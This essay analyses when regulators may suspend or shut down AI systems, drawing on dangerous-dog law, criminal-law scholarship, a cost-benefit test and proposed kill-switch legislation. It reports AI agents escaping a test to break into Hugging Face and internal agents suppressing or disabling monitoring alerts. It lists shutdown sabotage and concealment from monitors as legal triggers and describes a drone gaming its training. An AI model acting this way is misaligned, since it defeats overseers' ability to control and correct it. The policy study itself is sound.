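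If the owner is convicted under the 1991 Act because the dog was dangerously out of control, the court can make a contingent destruction order. Under this order, the dog will be destroyed unless the owner keeps it under control, for instance by muzzling it in public. In *R v Flack* (2008), the Court of Appeal said that judges should ordinarily consider such an order before ordering immediate destruction. The order can't deter the dog, which doesn't understand the condition, but it gives the owner a strong reason to control the dog.

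The rules on banned types are the harshest, because they apply even to dogs that have never misbehaved. When prosecutors allege that a dog is of a banned type, such as a pit bull terrier, the court presumes that it is unless the owner shows otherwise. The government added the XL Bully to the list in England and Wales after a series of fatal attacks. Since February 2024, an owner there has needed a certificate of exemption to keep one, which requires having the dog neutered and microchipped, insuring it, and keeping it muzzled and on a lead in public. Animal charities complain that a dog's type is a poor guide to whether it will bite.

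The owner pays for nearly all of this. He buys the muzzle and the insurance, and after a conviction the court can order him to pay for kennelling the dog and destroying it. The law also gives the right of appeal to him, not to the dog.

Laws on dangerous dogs are good evidence that a legal system can restrain something dangerous in stages, without finding it guilty. They allow this even though dogs can suffer, which no one has shown of AI models. The comparison is weaker on disruption, because suspending a popular model disrupts the work of everyone who uses it, while muzzling a dog inconveniences one household.

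Product recalls are closer to AI in scale. Under Britain's General Product Safety Regulations 2005, an authority can order a recall if it has reasonable grounds to believe that a product is dangerous, though generally only when lesser steps would not be enough. The deodand, sometimes mentioned as a precedent, is less useful. Under this old English rule, an animal or object that caused someone's death was forfeit to the Crown, but the owner usually paid its value and kept it, so a cart that had killed someone could return to use. Parliament abolished the rule in 1846, after juries began imposing large deodands on railway companies.

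### The rights of the people behind the machine

An obvious objection is that an AI system's developer and users have rights, even if the system has none. Writing about offenders, Bottoms and Brownsword drew on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin to argue that only a competing right can defeat an individual's right. A detained offender is certain to lose his freedom, while the public only might lose its safety. Likewise, customers are certain to lose a suspended model, while the attack the regulator fears may never happen.

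Calling the measure protective is not enough to justify it. In his dissent in *Salerno*, Justice Thurgood Marshall imagined Congress finding that unemployed people commit much of the country's violent crime, much of it at night. He said the majority's reasoning would allow Congress to impose a night-time curfew on everyone without a job, because the purpose would be safety and not punishment. A government could just as easily describe an order against a company it disliked as a safety measure.

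Destroying a machine could sometimes be harder to justify because it is not a person. The 2024 chapter on robots gives the example of someone who shoots down an expensive drone to stop it taking pictures. German self-defence law does not require the defender to weigh the value of what he destroys against the interest he protects. But it is unclear whether self-defence covers an attack by a non-human. If it doesn't, the shooter may have to argue that he chose the lesser evil, and then the price of the drone counts against him.

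Defenders of the lower bar can accept all of this, because they need only argue that the bar is lower when the system has no claim of its own, not that there is no bar. People also usually lose less when a system is suspended than a prisoner does. A programmer without her usual coding assistant can often switch to another, and the developer keeps its staff, its other products and the weights. But if a hospital relied on a model to spot failing patients, switching it off could lead to deaths, and the danger needed to justify doing so would be correspondingly greater.

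### The protections of a trial

Another objection is that making a measure civil may free the state from providing the procedural protections it owes a criminal defendant. Ferzan describes a tempting solution for governments that find the criminal law too restrictive: "Don't blame; detain." Ashworth thinks civil preventive orders let a government sidestep the presumption of innocence. Britain's control orders are an example. Under a 2005 law, the Home Secretary could restrict where a person worked, whom he met and when he left home, on reasonable grounds for suspecting that he was involved in terrorism. The government replaced these orders in 2011, but Ferzan considers the new measures largely the same.

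The temptation is greater with machines because no presumption of harmlessness restrains officials. Bottoms and Brownsword saw a related weakness in Floud and Young's report, which held that public fear turns a risk into a danger. They warned that this view could allow mass detention based on irrational fears. AI frightens many people, and some of their fears will be mistaken. The June order against Fable and Mythos also had no public equivalent of the written findings a judge must give when detaining a suspect.

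The usual reply is that a state can keep these protections without requiring an offence. Kansas gave Hendricks a jury and had to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, although the proceeding was civil. Ferzan tentatively recommends the same standard of proof for her scheme of preventive restraint, which would also require regular reviews and an act in pursuit of a harmful plan. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin would require a crime or imminently risky conduct, a risk high enough to match the restraint, and the least drastic measure that reduces that risk.

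Not all of this has to carry over to AI. Proof beyond reasonable doubt mainly protects innocent people from prison and disgrace, so a lower standard seems reasonable for a machine. But a developer still needs to know the evidence to answer it, and customers need to know when the suspension will be reviewed. Some version of the act requirement is also useful because it forces officials to point to something specific, such as a test in which the AI system demonstrated the dangerous ability. Other experts could then try to repeat the test.

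A regulator may have to shut a system down before holding a hearing. *The Jurisprudence of Prevention* (1989) describes a similar practice in public health law, where courts defer to expert officials and review a restriction once it is in force. This is troubling when the restriction is on a person, who can never get back a month of wrongful confinement. A company can get its service back, and money can make up for much of what it lost in the meantime. Deletion, however, can't be reversed. British courts don't let anyone destroy a dog until the owner's time to appeal has run out, and a regulator could preserve a model's weights for the same reason.

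## The case that switching off is rarely justified

An AI system may have no right to stay on, but it doesn't follow that anyone should often switch it off. Sceptics think incapacitation suits a kind of danger that AI systems seldom pose. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Incapacitation suits a danger that is lasting and lodged in one offender, such as a burglar who will go on burgling unless someone locks him up.
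2. An AI system's danger is usually something else: a fault that its developer can repair, a misuse by another person, or a trait that every copy shares.
3. The system loses nothing by being off, so the whole burden falls on its developers and users, who may have done nothing wrong.
4. Laws that bind people can achieve much the same benefits at a lower cost.

This case combines several writers' views. Abbott and Sarch supply much of the third and fourth premises, although they argue against criminal punishment of AI, not shutdown in general. Giannini classes them as moderates because they think there is a coherent case for punishing AI and reject it only on balance. Lemley and Casey (2019) discuss shutdown directly in *Remedies for Robots*. They call it the "robot death penalty" and think it should probably be rare.

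### Faults, misuse and copies

Lemley and Casey open with a drone that engineers were training to stay inside a circle and fly towards its centre. The drone did well at first, but then began turning away from the centre whenever it came near the edge, and left the circle. The engineers eventually realised that each time the drone had strayed outside, someone had turned it off and carried it back in, so it had learned that leaving was a quick way to return. Switching it off again would only have reinforced this behaviour, so the engineers needed to change the training.

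According to Giannini's summary, the philosopher Peter Asaro thinks that reforming an offender means correcting a moral character, and that correcting anything else is just fixing a problem. If a developer can fix the problem within days, a three-year suspension makes little sense. A conviction would not fix it either because, as Lima and colleagues note, legal punishment in its present form does not reprogram anything.

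Misuse is different because the lasting danger may come from the user. Abbott and Sarch think a person is behind almost all AI crimes, such as a hacker who uses an AI system to empty bank accounts. Existing law can punish the hacker, who might find another tool if a court took this one away.

The third kind of danger is a trait shared by every copy. Lemley and Casey say it would make no sense to shut down the one robot that caused harm while others ran the same code. Fleets that pool what they learn, such as Tesla's cars, raise the same problem. The whole fleet might have to stop unless engineers could isolate the faulty input. The exception is a manufacturing defect confined to a single robot or batch.

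This last point supports the sceptics less than the other two. Stopping every copy is more disruptive than locking up one burglar, but if every copy has the dangerous trait, the harm can also happen in thousands of places at once, which is a stronger reason to act.

### Crimes without a guilty person

Blaming the user or developer works only if one of them is to blame. Abbott and Sarch concentrate on cases where nobody is.

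Random Darknet Shopper, a program in an art project, received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace. Its purchases were sent to a Swiss gallery and included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. In 2015, Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy. Prosecutors could have pursued the people who supplied the bitcoin and hosted the exhibition.

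Abbott and Sarch then imagine a harder case. A university uses an AI system to buy class materials for new students. The system learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material and has it sent to student housing, where it kills students. The programmers and the university have lawful aims and take reasonable care, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the purchase. No one intends the deaths or is criminally negligent, and no one is committing a lesser crime that could make them liable for the deaths.

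Abbott and Sarch use the term Hard AI Crime for cases where a machine does something that would be criminal if a person did it, but no identifiable person has acted with criminal culpability. Sometimes too many people contributed to the system, or did so too long ago, for a court to trace the harm to any of them. In other cases, several people were each careless in ways too trivial to criminalise. Abbott and Sarch argue that prosecutors should not always keep looking until they find a human culprit, since that would mean criminalising every momentary lapse of attention.

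They ask three questions about any punishment: whether it does enough good, whether it respects limits such as the rule against punishing people more than they deserve, and whether anything else would work better. They think punishing AI could pass the first two tests. It could deter developers, owners and users, who would lose money if a court destroyed their system. They also assume that AI has no well-being to protect, so punishing it would not treat it unfairly.

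A court would still need a substitute for the guilty mind. Abbott and Sarch consider three:

- The court could attribute a developer's state of mind to the system, as courts attribute an employee's to a company. This fails in exactly the hard cases, where no human had a guilty mind.
- Lawmakers could create offences that require no guilty mind. But criminal law normally also requires a voluntary act, so they would have to change that rule or give AI systems a legal duty to avoid certain harms.
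- The court could infer intent from behaviour. If a self-driving car watched for ways to make hitting a pedestrian more likely, and adjusted its driving accordingly, the court could say that it intended to hit him. The expert evidence might be prohibitively expensive.

None of these is ready to use, but Abbott and Sarch think they show that punishing AI is not simply confused, as hitting a crashed computer would be.

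### The costs of convicting a machine

Punishing AI fails their third test because it costs too much compared with the alternatives. They list four main costs, apart from the practical difficulties:

- **Conceptual confusion.** Courts would have to apply ideas such as culpability to something that may have no mental states. Overusing legal fictions could weaken public trust in the law.
- **Expressive costs.** A conviction might suggest that an AI system is a responsible actor on a par with a human being. People might then expect too much of AI systems in positions of trust, which is especially risky for vulnerable users.
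- **Spillover.** The punishment would harm innocent people who own, build or use the system.
- **Rights creep.** A court can convict only a legal person. Lawmakers could give AI systems legal duties and no rights, but rights tend to accumulate.

Lemley and Casey use companies as their example of rights creep. Justice Louis Brandeis warned in 1933 that granting corporations too many rights could allow them to dominate the state. The US Supreme Court has since held that the government may not restrict companies' independent spending on political speech, and has recognised a for-profit company's claim to religious belief. They suggest that robots might one day gain a right not to be shut down without due process. If so, convicting AI systems in order to switch them off could eventually make this harder to do.

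These drawbacks matter less if the aim is protection. A regulator who suspends a model under a safety order doesn't have to treat it as a legal person, find a guilty mind or condemn anyone. Of the four, only spillover clearly remains. Abbott and Sarch make a good case against putting an AI system on trial, but most of it doesn't apply to suspending one.

### Laws that bind people

Abbott and Sarch prefer modest changes to the laws that apply to people. They suggest an AI Abuse Act that would prohibit malicious or reckless uses of AI and might also punish people who fail to design, test or monitor their systems responsibly. *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* also gives regulatory offences a role in preventing accidents.

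New offences of this kind would rarely cover a Hard AI Crime, since they still require someone to have behaved badly. Abbott and Sarch therefore propose that every AI system have a Responsible Person. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, or the developer if there is no owner, or the user if nobody can identify a developer. The Responsible Person would have a legal duty to supervise the system and could be convicted for neglecting that duty. Abbott and Sarch have serious reservations about convicting someone who supervised the system properly.

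To compensate victims, they suggest either civil claims against the Responsible Person or a fund. The US already has a fund for people injured by certain vaccines, which pays without proof of fault and gets its money from a tax on vaccines. In the university example, a similar fund could compensate the students' families even if everyone had been careful.

Victims might want more than this. Ungless and colleagues doubt that punishing developers or users would necessarily satisfy people the way punishing the AI itself would.

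A more serious weakness is timing. The threat of liability encourages care beforehand, and compensation helps victims afterwards, but neither stops a system that is already ordering radioactive material. Someone has to cancel the orders and turn the system off. A sensible Responsible Person would do so at once, partly for fear of prosecution, so in an emergency, laws that bind people may work by getting someone to switch the system off sooner.

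### The "robot death penalty"

Lemley and Casey approach the subject from the law of remedies, which determines what a court can order once someone has won a case. They accept that a court could probably order a robot shut down over its owner's objections. Courts already order pets that repeatedly attack others to be killed and unreasonably dangerous machines to be shut down.

They would consider switching off a robot when it is causing unjustified harm that can't otherwise be stopped, either because nobody understands how the robot works or because the harm is inseparable from its programming. They also want strong evidence that the robot does more harm than good, and there must be no less intrusive solution. Often a company can restore an earlier version that worked and change it to prevent the same failure.

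The main argument for caution is that society might lose a system's benefits along with its harms. A system that learns for itself may behave unusually in both good and bad ways, and the two may be connected. Suppose a diagnostic system's sensitivity to odd details lets it catch rare cancers that other systems miss, but also causes occasional false alarms. Destroying the system would stop the false alarms, but patients would also lose the early diagnoses.

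They also worry that courts will be too quick to shut down new systems while leaving flawed older practices alone. A predictive policing algorithm may be biased, but the alternative may be the gut instincts of many police officers, some of them openly racist. To judge whether a shutdown does any good, a court has to know what people will use instead.

They are less protective of systems that are easy to replace. If competing products are available, they say, society probably wants to shut down a robot that falls below the standard of care. They even raise the possibility of shutting down the worst 10% of robots in a category every year, to push manufacturers to improve.

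Lemley and Casey's caution also concerns a harsher measure than suspension, since by shutting down a robot they mean destroying all of its underlying code. Suspending a model would preserve whatever was unique about it. They also note that taking a robot out of service lets engineers run tests that would be impossible while people depended on it. In that case, switching the robot off is one step in repairing it.

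### Ordering a learning system to change

The sceptics' case depends on less drastic remedies being available. One is an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. Injunctions against robots have advantages because a robot will follow an order once someone has translated it into code, and a manufacturer can update machines it has already sold, as Tesla does with its cars.

Lemley and Casey point out, however, that the defendant will often be the robot's owner, who may have neither the skill nor the right to alter its software. The court might be able to do little more than tell the owner to ask the supplier for a change, or have the robot taken off the market until it complies.

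The order also has to be precise. Human drivers know they may cross a double yellow line to avoid a child, but a robot may need to be told how much risk of a head-on collision is justified to avoid a child, an adult, a dog, a deer or a squirrel. A judge can't simply order the company to obey the law, and might have to specify that the car must stop if the chance of a pedestrian stepping into the road exceeds 0.2%. Today's language models infer unstated exceptions better than the systems of 2019 did, but a court could not rely on them to do so every time.

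The hardest problem is getting a system to unlearn something. If a court bans an algorithm from considering race when it predicts reoffending, the algorithm may rely on the street where someone grew up, which is a close proxy for race in a segregated city. Bans can also backfire. Men reoffend more than women, so an algorithm that ignores gender will overestimate the risk that women pose.

Lemley and Casey advise courts to specify the result they want and give the company time to develop and test a solution, because hurried code is often bad code. This is sensible, but the court still has to decide whether the system should run in the meantime. It probably should if the fault is minor, but if the fault could kill people, the months needed for a careful repair are a reason to suspend the system until the repair is ready.

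### The burden on innocent people

The third premise makes one claim about the machine and another about the people around it. Reason's *Roombas in the Big House?* illustrates the first with an imagined robot butler that jumps the queue at a pharmacy. Fifty lashes might satisfy the other customers, but the robot would feel nothing.

Abbott and Sarch also think that AI feels nothing, but they discuss whether it could have interests anyway. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued that things can be good or bad for a plant because of its natural functions, even though plants feel nothing. In that limited sense, a system designed to carry out tasks might have an interest in staying in working order. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that real interests require desires and at least some awareness, which plants lack. On his view, an AI system without awareness loses nothing by being switched off.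 Abbott and Sarch do not settle whether AI could have interests.

The spillover objection is that switching off an AI system harms the people around it. Similarly, when a court fines a company, the money ultimately comes from shareholders who may have known nothing about the crime, and employees can suffer too. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who is otherwise sympathetic to punishing robots, worries about an owner whose robot is unique, hard to replace, or very expensive compared with the harm it caused.

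One reply is that the owner's loss isn't punishment, because the state doesn't impose it for an offence she committed. Abbott and Sarch find this unsatisfying, since the state still knowingly harms an innocent person.

Some writers point out that nearly all punishment harms innocent people. When a parent goes to prison, the children suffer, yet few people conclude that courts should never imprison parents. These writers argue that the state should instead try to reduce the harm. For companies, one proposal would recover fines from the incentive pay of managers who contributed to the crime. For AI, a court could order reprogramming instead of destruction, or require a fund to cover the costs.

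This reply shows that spillover doesn't rule out switching a system off, but the comparison with prison and corporate fines is imperfect. A prisoner bears much of the burden of the sentence himself, and shareholders chose to invest and may have profited from the crime. A hospital that relied on a suspended model did neither, and there is no guilty party inside the model to share the burden.

Developers have a weaker claim to innocence than users. Giannini describes an analogy from the legal scholars Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend, in which a zoo manager releases a tiger and then tells a bitten passer-by that tigers are unpredictable. Nobody would accept this excuse, and a company that knowingly releases an unpredictable AI system can't easily use it either. But Gless and her co-authors don't want developers to be liable for every foreseeable harm, because that would hold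 back useful technology. They think society will have to accept some remaining risk.

Leaving a dangerous system on also puts innocent people at risk, like the students in Abbott and Sarch's example. A regulator therefore has to compare the harm to innocent users from switching the system off with the harm to innocent victims from leaving it on. Spillover harm to users is a reason to make this comparison carefully, and sometimes to compensate them, but it doesn't settle which group should bear the loss.

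### Faults that nobody can repair

The second premise is weakest when a fault is hard to repair. Suppose a medical model occasionally recommends a fatal dose. Its developer blocks every known example, but new ones keep appearing and nobody can find the cause. The fault involves no ill will, but for patients it is as lasting as a burglar's habit of stealing.

Lemley and Casey's conditions for the robot death penalty describe much the same situation. The sceptics and their critics therefore both accept that shutdown can be right when a system is gravely dangerous and nobody can repair or contain it. They disagree mainly about how often that happens.

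A sceptic could reply that a fault is beyond repair only until someone finds a solution, which might happen next month. This is a good argument against deleting the model, but it gives little reason to leave the model on during the search. Suspending the model until the developer proves the repair works would answer the objection.

Punishing a hacker who misuses an AI system is the natural response when the police can find him and the damage is limited. But if anyone with a clever prompt can get instructions for making a pathogen, the police would have to find every dangerous user before any of them succeeded. Restricting the model could be much easier, even though the users are to blame.

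### What remains to be tested

To find out whether most dangerous faults can be repaired, researchers would need records of how long developers took to fix each fault, whether it came back, and how much harm it did in the meantime. A high repair rate wouldn't be enough to show that switching off is rarely justified if the few lasting faults caused most of the deaths.

The frequency of Hard AI Crimes is also unknown. Abbott and Sarch say there would be far less need to respond if one happened every decade than if they happened daily. In 2019 they saw no evidence that such crimes were common and knew of no high-profile cases, though they expected the balance might change as AI became more active. They were writing about systems that each did one narrow task. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were much more capable, but the break-in was a Hard AI Crime only if nobody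 at OpenAI was criminally reckless or negligent.

The fourth premise needs a different test. Researchers could compare how much serious harm occurs in places or industries that rely on liability alone and in those where regulators can also suspend systems. The result might depend on developers' finances, because a company that can't pay for the damage it causes has less to fear from being sued.

Evidence of this kind can't fully settle whether an AI system has interests or how much loss a state may impose on innocent users to protect other innocent people, because both questions are partly philosophical.

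## How dangerous a system must be

A regulator who has to compare harm to victims with harm to users needs a common scale, and the usual tool is a cost-benefit test. The test can't settle every case, but it separates the facts that matter and shows how far apart two people's estimates must be before they disagree about what to do.

### A cost-benefit test

Suppose a regulator is thinking of suspending a system for T months. Suspension pays when

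e × (r − a) × H × T > L

where

- r is the number of harmful events the system causes in a month, or the chance of one if such events are rare
- a is the number that whatever replaces the system would cause
- H is the harm done by each event
- e is the share of the danger that suspension actually removes, from 0 to 1
- L is what developers and users lose over the T months.

The regulator takes the harm the system would do, subtracts the harm its replacement would do, and counts only the part of the difference that suspension can prevent. If that is more than people would lose by going without the system, suspension is worthwhile.

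It is easy to forget that when a model goes offline, its users switch to another model or do the job by hand, and either can cause harm. Lemley and Casey had this in mind when they asked what would replace a biased policing algorithm. The share e accounts for danger that continues elsewhere. If a criminal can get the same help from a leaked copy, for example, suspending the official service removes only part of the threat. A regulator should count each kind of leftover danger only once, in either a or e.

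L does not include any loss to the system itself. The presumption of harmlessness that protects citizens does not apply to machines, so the test has no extra weight in favor of leaving them alone. Anyone who thinks an AI system has interests would have to add the harm to those interests to L.

If losses build up at a steady rate of c a month, then L is c × T, and T cancels out of both sides. The test becomes e × (r − a) × H > c, and the system is dangerous enough to suspend when r is above a + c/(e × H). On these assumptions, a suspension that is worthwhile for one month is also worthwhile for ten. In practice, c falls as customers find substitutes, and r falls as the developer repairs the fault. The regulator should therefore repeat the test regularly and lift the suspension once the system no longer meets it.

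### A robotaxi fleet

If a robotaxi fleet causes three serious injuries a month on journeys where human drivers would cause five, r − a is −2. Taking the fleet off the road would lead to about two more serious injuries a month, so the regulator can leave it running without knowing what an injury costs or how much the company makes.

This depends on how passengers would travel instead. If half of them took a train or stayed at home, human drivers would cover half the distance and cause about 2.5 injuries. The fleet would then be slightly more dangerous than its replacement, and suspending it would prevent one injury every two months. The regulator would have to weigh that against the lost journeys.

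Real robotaxis seem to do better than this imaginary fleet. Researchers at Waymo, which runs the largest American service, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 with those of human drivers in the same areas. They estimated that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian. At that rate, the cars would have less than one serious crash for every five that human drivers have over the same distance. Waymo has an interest in the result, and serious crashes are so rare that the 85% figure is based on only a handful. The estimates are also weak evidence about other companies' cars.

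A fleet that rarely crashes might also have a particular fault, like failing to stop for school buses. The regulator should then apply the test to a narrower restriction, such as keeping the cars away from school routes until the company has corrected the software. California considered more than the crash rate when it suspended Cruise's robotaxis in 2023.

### A small chance of an enormous loss

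Injuries on the road are common enough to count. Catastrophes aren't, so r has to be an estimated probability.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each month of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster, perhaps by helping someone make a pathogen. Suspending it would cost developers and users $300 million a month and would only halve the risk, because other sources of help would remain. The table compares this model with one ten times as dangerous.

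| Monthly chance of the disaster | Expected loss per month | Loss that suspension prevents | Cost of suspension | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | $50 million | $300 million | Leave it on |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $500 million | $300 million | Suspend it |

The break-even point is 6 in 10,000 a month, or roughly 1 in 1,700. Nobody can reliably tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000, so two competent experts could look at the same evidence about a model and place it in different rows of the table.

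The other terms can move the break-even point just as far. If suspension removed only a tenth of the danger, the model would have to pose a monthly risk of 3 in 1,000 before switching it off was justified. If suspension cost $30 million a month, a monthly risk of 6 in 100,000 would be enough.

Passing the test doesn't make suspension the best choice, either. Compared with doing nothing, suspending the more dangerous model would have a net benefit of $200 million a month, while a filter that removed 40% of the danger and cost $10 million a month would have a net benefit of $390 million a month.

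A more basic objection is that the test treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than losing $100 million for certain. Most people don't treat large risks this way. They insure their houses against fire even though the average policy costs more than it pays out, because a fire would ruin them. A country could probably absorb a thousand losses of $1 billion more easily than a single loss of $1 trillion, and it could never recover from a disaster that killed nearly everyone. For dangers like these, H should be larger than the financial cost of the damage.

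But someone can always imagine a bigger disaster. If H has no limit, even a tiny probability will justify switching off almost anything. Lawmakers have to set a threshold, and several have tried using fixed numbers.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American attempt is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Congress has not passed it.

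The bill covers an AI system only if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, and the company offers the system to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it. These figures measure size rather than danger, so a small company with a hazardous model would fall outside the bill. The Department of Homeland Security could change that, since the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

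The department could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident", which means one of four things:

1. Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. Concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
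4. A loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens in red-teaming or "other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave in a controlled environment.

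The figures for deaths and damage are roughly consistent with each other. They imply a value of $10 million per life, while the US Department of Transportation has recently used a little over $13 million when deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. But the figures apply only to the second kind of incident, so a system that hid one action from a monitor would qualify even if it did no damage.

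In every case, the department must find that an incident "has occurred", whereas the cost-benefit test is about future harm. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each month of causing the trillion-dollar disaster, the test would favour suspending it now, but the department would have to wait for an incident.

This might work well enough for systems that escape human control, since a system might deceive its monitors long before it killed anyone, but it works badly for misuse. A model that helps a terrorist may be doing what its user asks and hiding nothing, so the first covered incident could be the attack itself.

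Congressman Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to the June withdrawal of Fable and Mythos and the July break-in at Hugging Face. The June case doesn't match the bill well, because the government was reacting to a bypass rather than an incident. Officials could argue that a model that responds to a bypass is disobeying its developer in a high-stakes setting, which is one of the bill's examples of lost control. That would stretch the definition, and if researchers had demonstrated the bypass only in structured testing, the bill's exclusion for such testing would apply.

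The bill also contains a lower standard, but for a different purpose. When the department writes its rules, it must consider requiring companies to prepare a graduated response to a "credible risk" of a covered incident. The measures range from slowing the system to shutting it down, and include moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The department must also consider whether any of these steps could disrupt critical infrastructure.

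Being able to take these steps doesn't mean having to take them, and the emergency power still requires an incident. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which supports the bill, said it would let the government act when a deployed system poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm, but the text of the emergency power is narrower than that.

Any order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users and operators as far as is practical, and confirm its compliance. The department checks that the company has complied and reports to Congress.

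The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

A company that defies an order could face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. Even $20 million a day may be too low, since it is only about an eighth of the daily revenue of a company that takes in $60 billion a year. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

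The bill's largest gap is that it sets no expiry date for an order and no standard that a company must meet to restart its system. The department would decide the length of a suspension (T in the test) unless a court intervened.

### Whether the break-in at Hugging Face would count

OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. In August it called the incident a "warning shot", according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). The company saw the incident as evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and do dangerous things that no human told them to do.

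The break-in would probably not qualify on the harm figures alone, because nobody is known to have died and no public estimate of the damage is near $100 million. It looks much more like a loss of control, but OpenAI would have two arguments against calling it one.

One argument is that the agents were taking part in structured testing, since the run began as a test and the bill has no rule for a system that leaves the test environment. The government could reply that nobody was testing anything on Hugging Face's servers, and that the open internet is not a controlled environment. The government's reading is better. The exclusion makes sense because developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour where it can't hurt anyone, and that reason doesn't apply when agents attack another company. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a court could disagree.

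OpenAI might also say that the agents were pursuing the goal it had set, and that only their methods were unintended. The bill's examples support the government's case on this point, because several of them, such as subverting a monitor, are about methods.

The text doesn't deal with an escape from a test, perhaps because it was written before OpenAI's announcement. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days earlier. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects anyone outside the test.

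An order might still have come too late to prevent the break-in. Hugging Face had already shut the agents out by the time OpenAI realized they were its own, and the bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident. But the department could have stopped OpenAI from running the model again until the company had shown that its test environment was secure.

The bill may apply more clearly to a later disclosure. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents did this in ordinary work, the testing exclusion would not apply and the department wouldn't have to show any damage. The bill could then authorise a shutdown over a suppressed alert, even though it is unclear whether it would authorise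 one over a break-in at another company.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Boone reports that Bonta argues this is a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

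A nuisance claim doesn't have to meet the bill's threshold of 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, so a court could order changes after a smaller incident. But a lawsuit is slow. Bonta filed his almost four months after OpenAI's announcement, and a judge still has to decide it.

### Higher and lower thresholds

Governor Gavin Newsom also wants California to be able to act faster in an emergency. On 18 November he released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report written with advice from four outside experts. It recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Companies would also have to undergo independent testing during training and development, and after release.

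The power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). California's threshold would therefore depend on the company's behavior as well as the danger. This sensibly avoids ordering a company to stop a system it has already stopped, but it assumes that the company knows what its system is doing. For four days in July, OpenAI had not refused to act, but it also didn't know that the agents were its own.

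Faster reporting would help with this. Newsweek reports that companies would have to disclose most safety incidents within 48 hours, down from 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours.

All of this would need new legislation. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and its definition of catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill in December 2026 that would lower that threshold to one and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. Her office says it is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in.

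A threshold of one makes sense for reporting, which takes little effort and helps officials notice patterns, but it would be too low to trigger a shutdown automatically. The imaginary robotaxi fleet would cross it three times a month while preventing more injuries than it caused. Any widely used medical model might cross it too.

In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Newsom vetoed it. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that he has now revived the shutdown idea, though he maintains that the veto was right at the time.

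Anthropic has proposed a higher threshold. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relies on reporting by Politico, describes a draft that the company gave to US lawmakers. Under the draft, the government could seek to block a model that posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and the department would then have to persuade a federal judge to block the model.

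Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, this draft allows action before anything has gone wrong. But it can rule out suspensions that pass the cost-benefit test. Suspending the model with a 1 in 1,000 monthly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster passes the test, but a judge might not call that risk imminent. Another model might be almost certain to cause $900 million in damage next month, and suspending it might prevent half of that damage at a cost of $300 million. Suspension would then save a net $150 million, but the draft wouldn't allow it because the damage would be too small.

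Anthropic has an interest in making its models hard to block, especially after the June order. But its point about procedure is fair, because nobody had to show a judge any evidence before the two models went offline.

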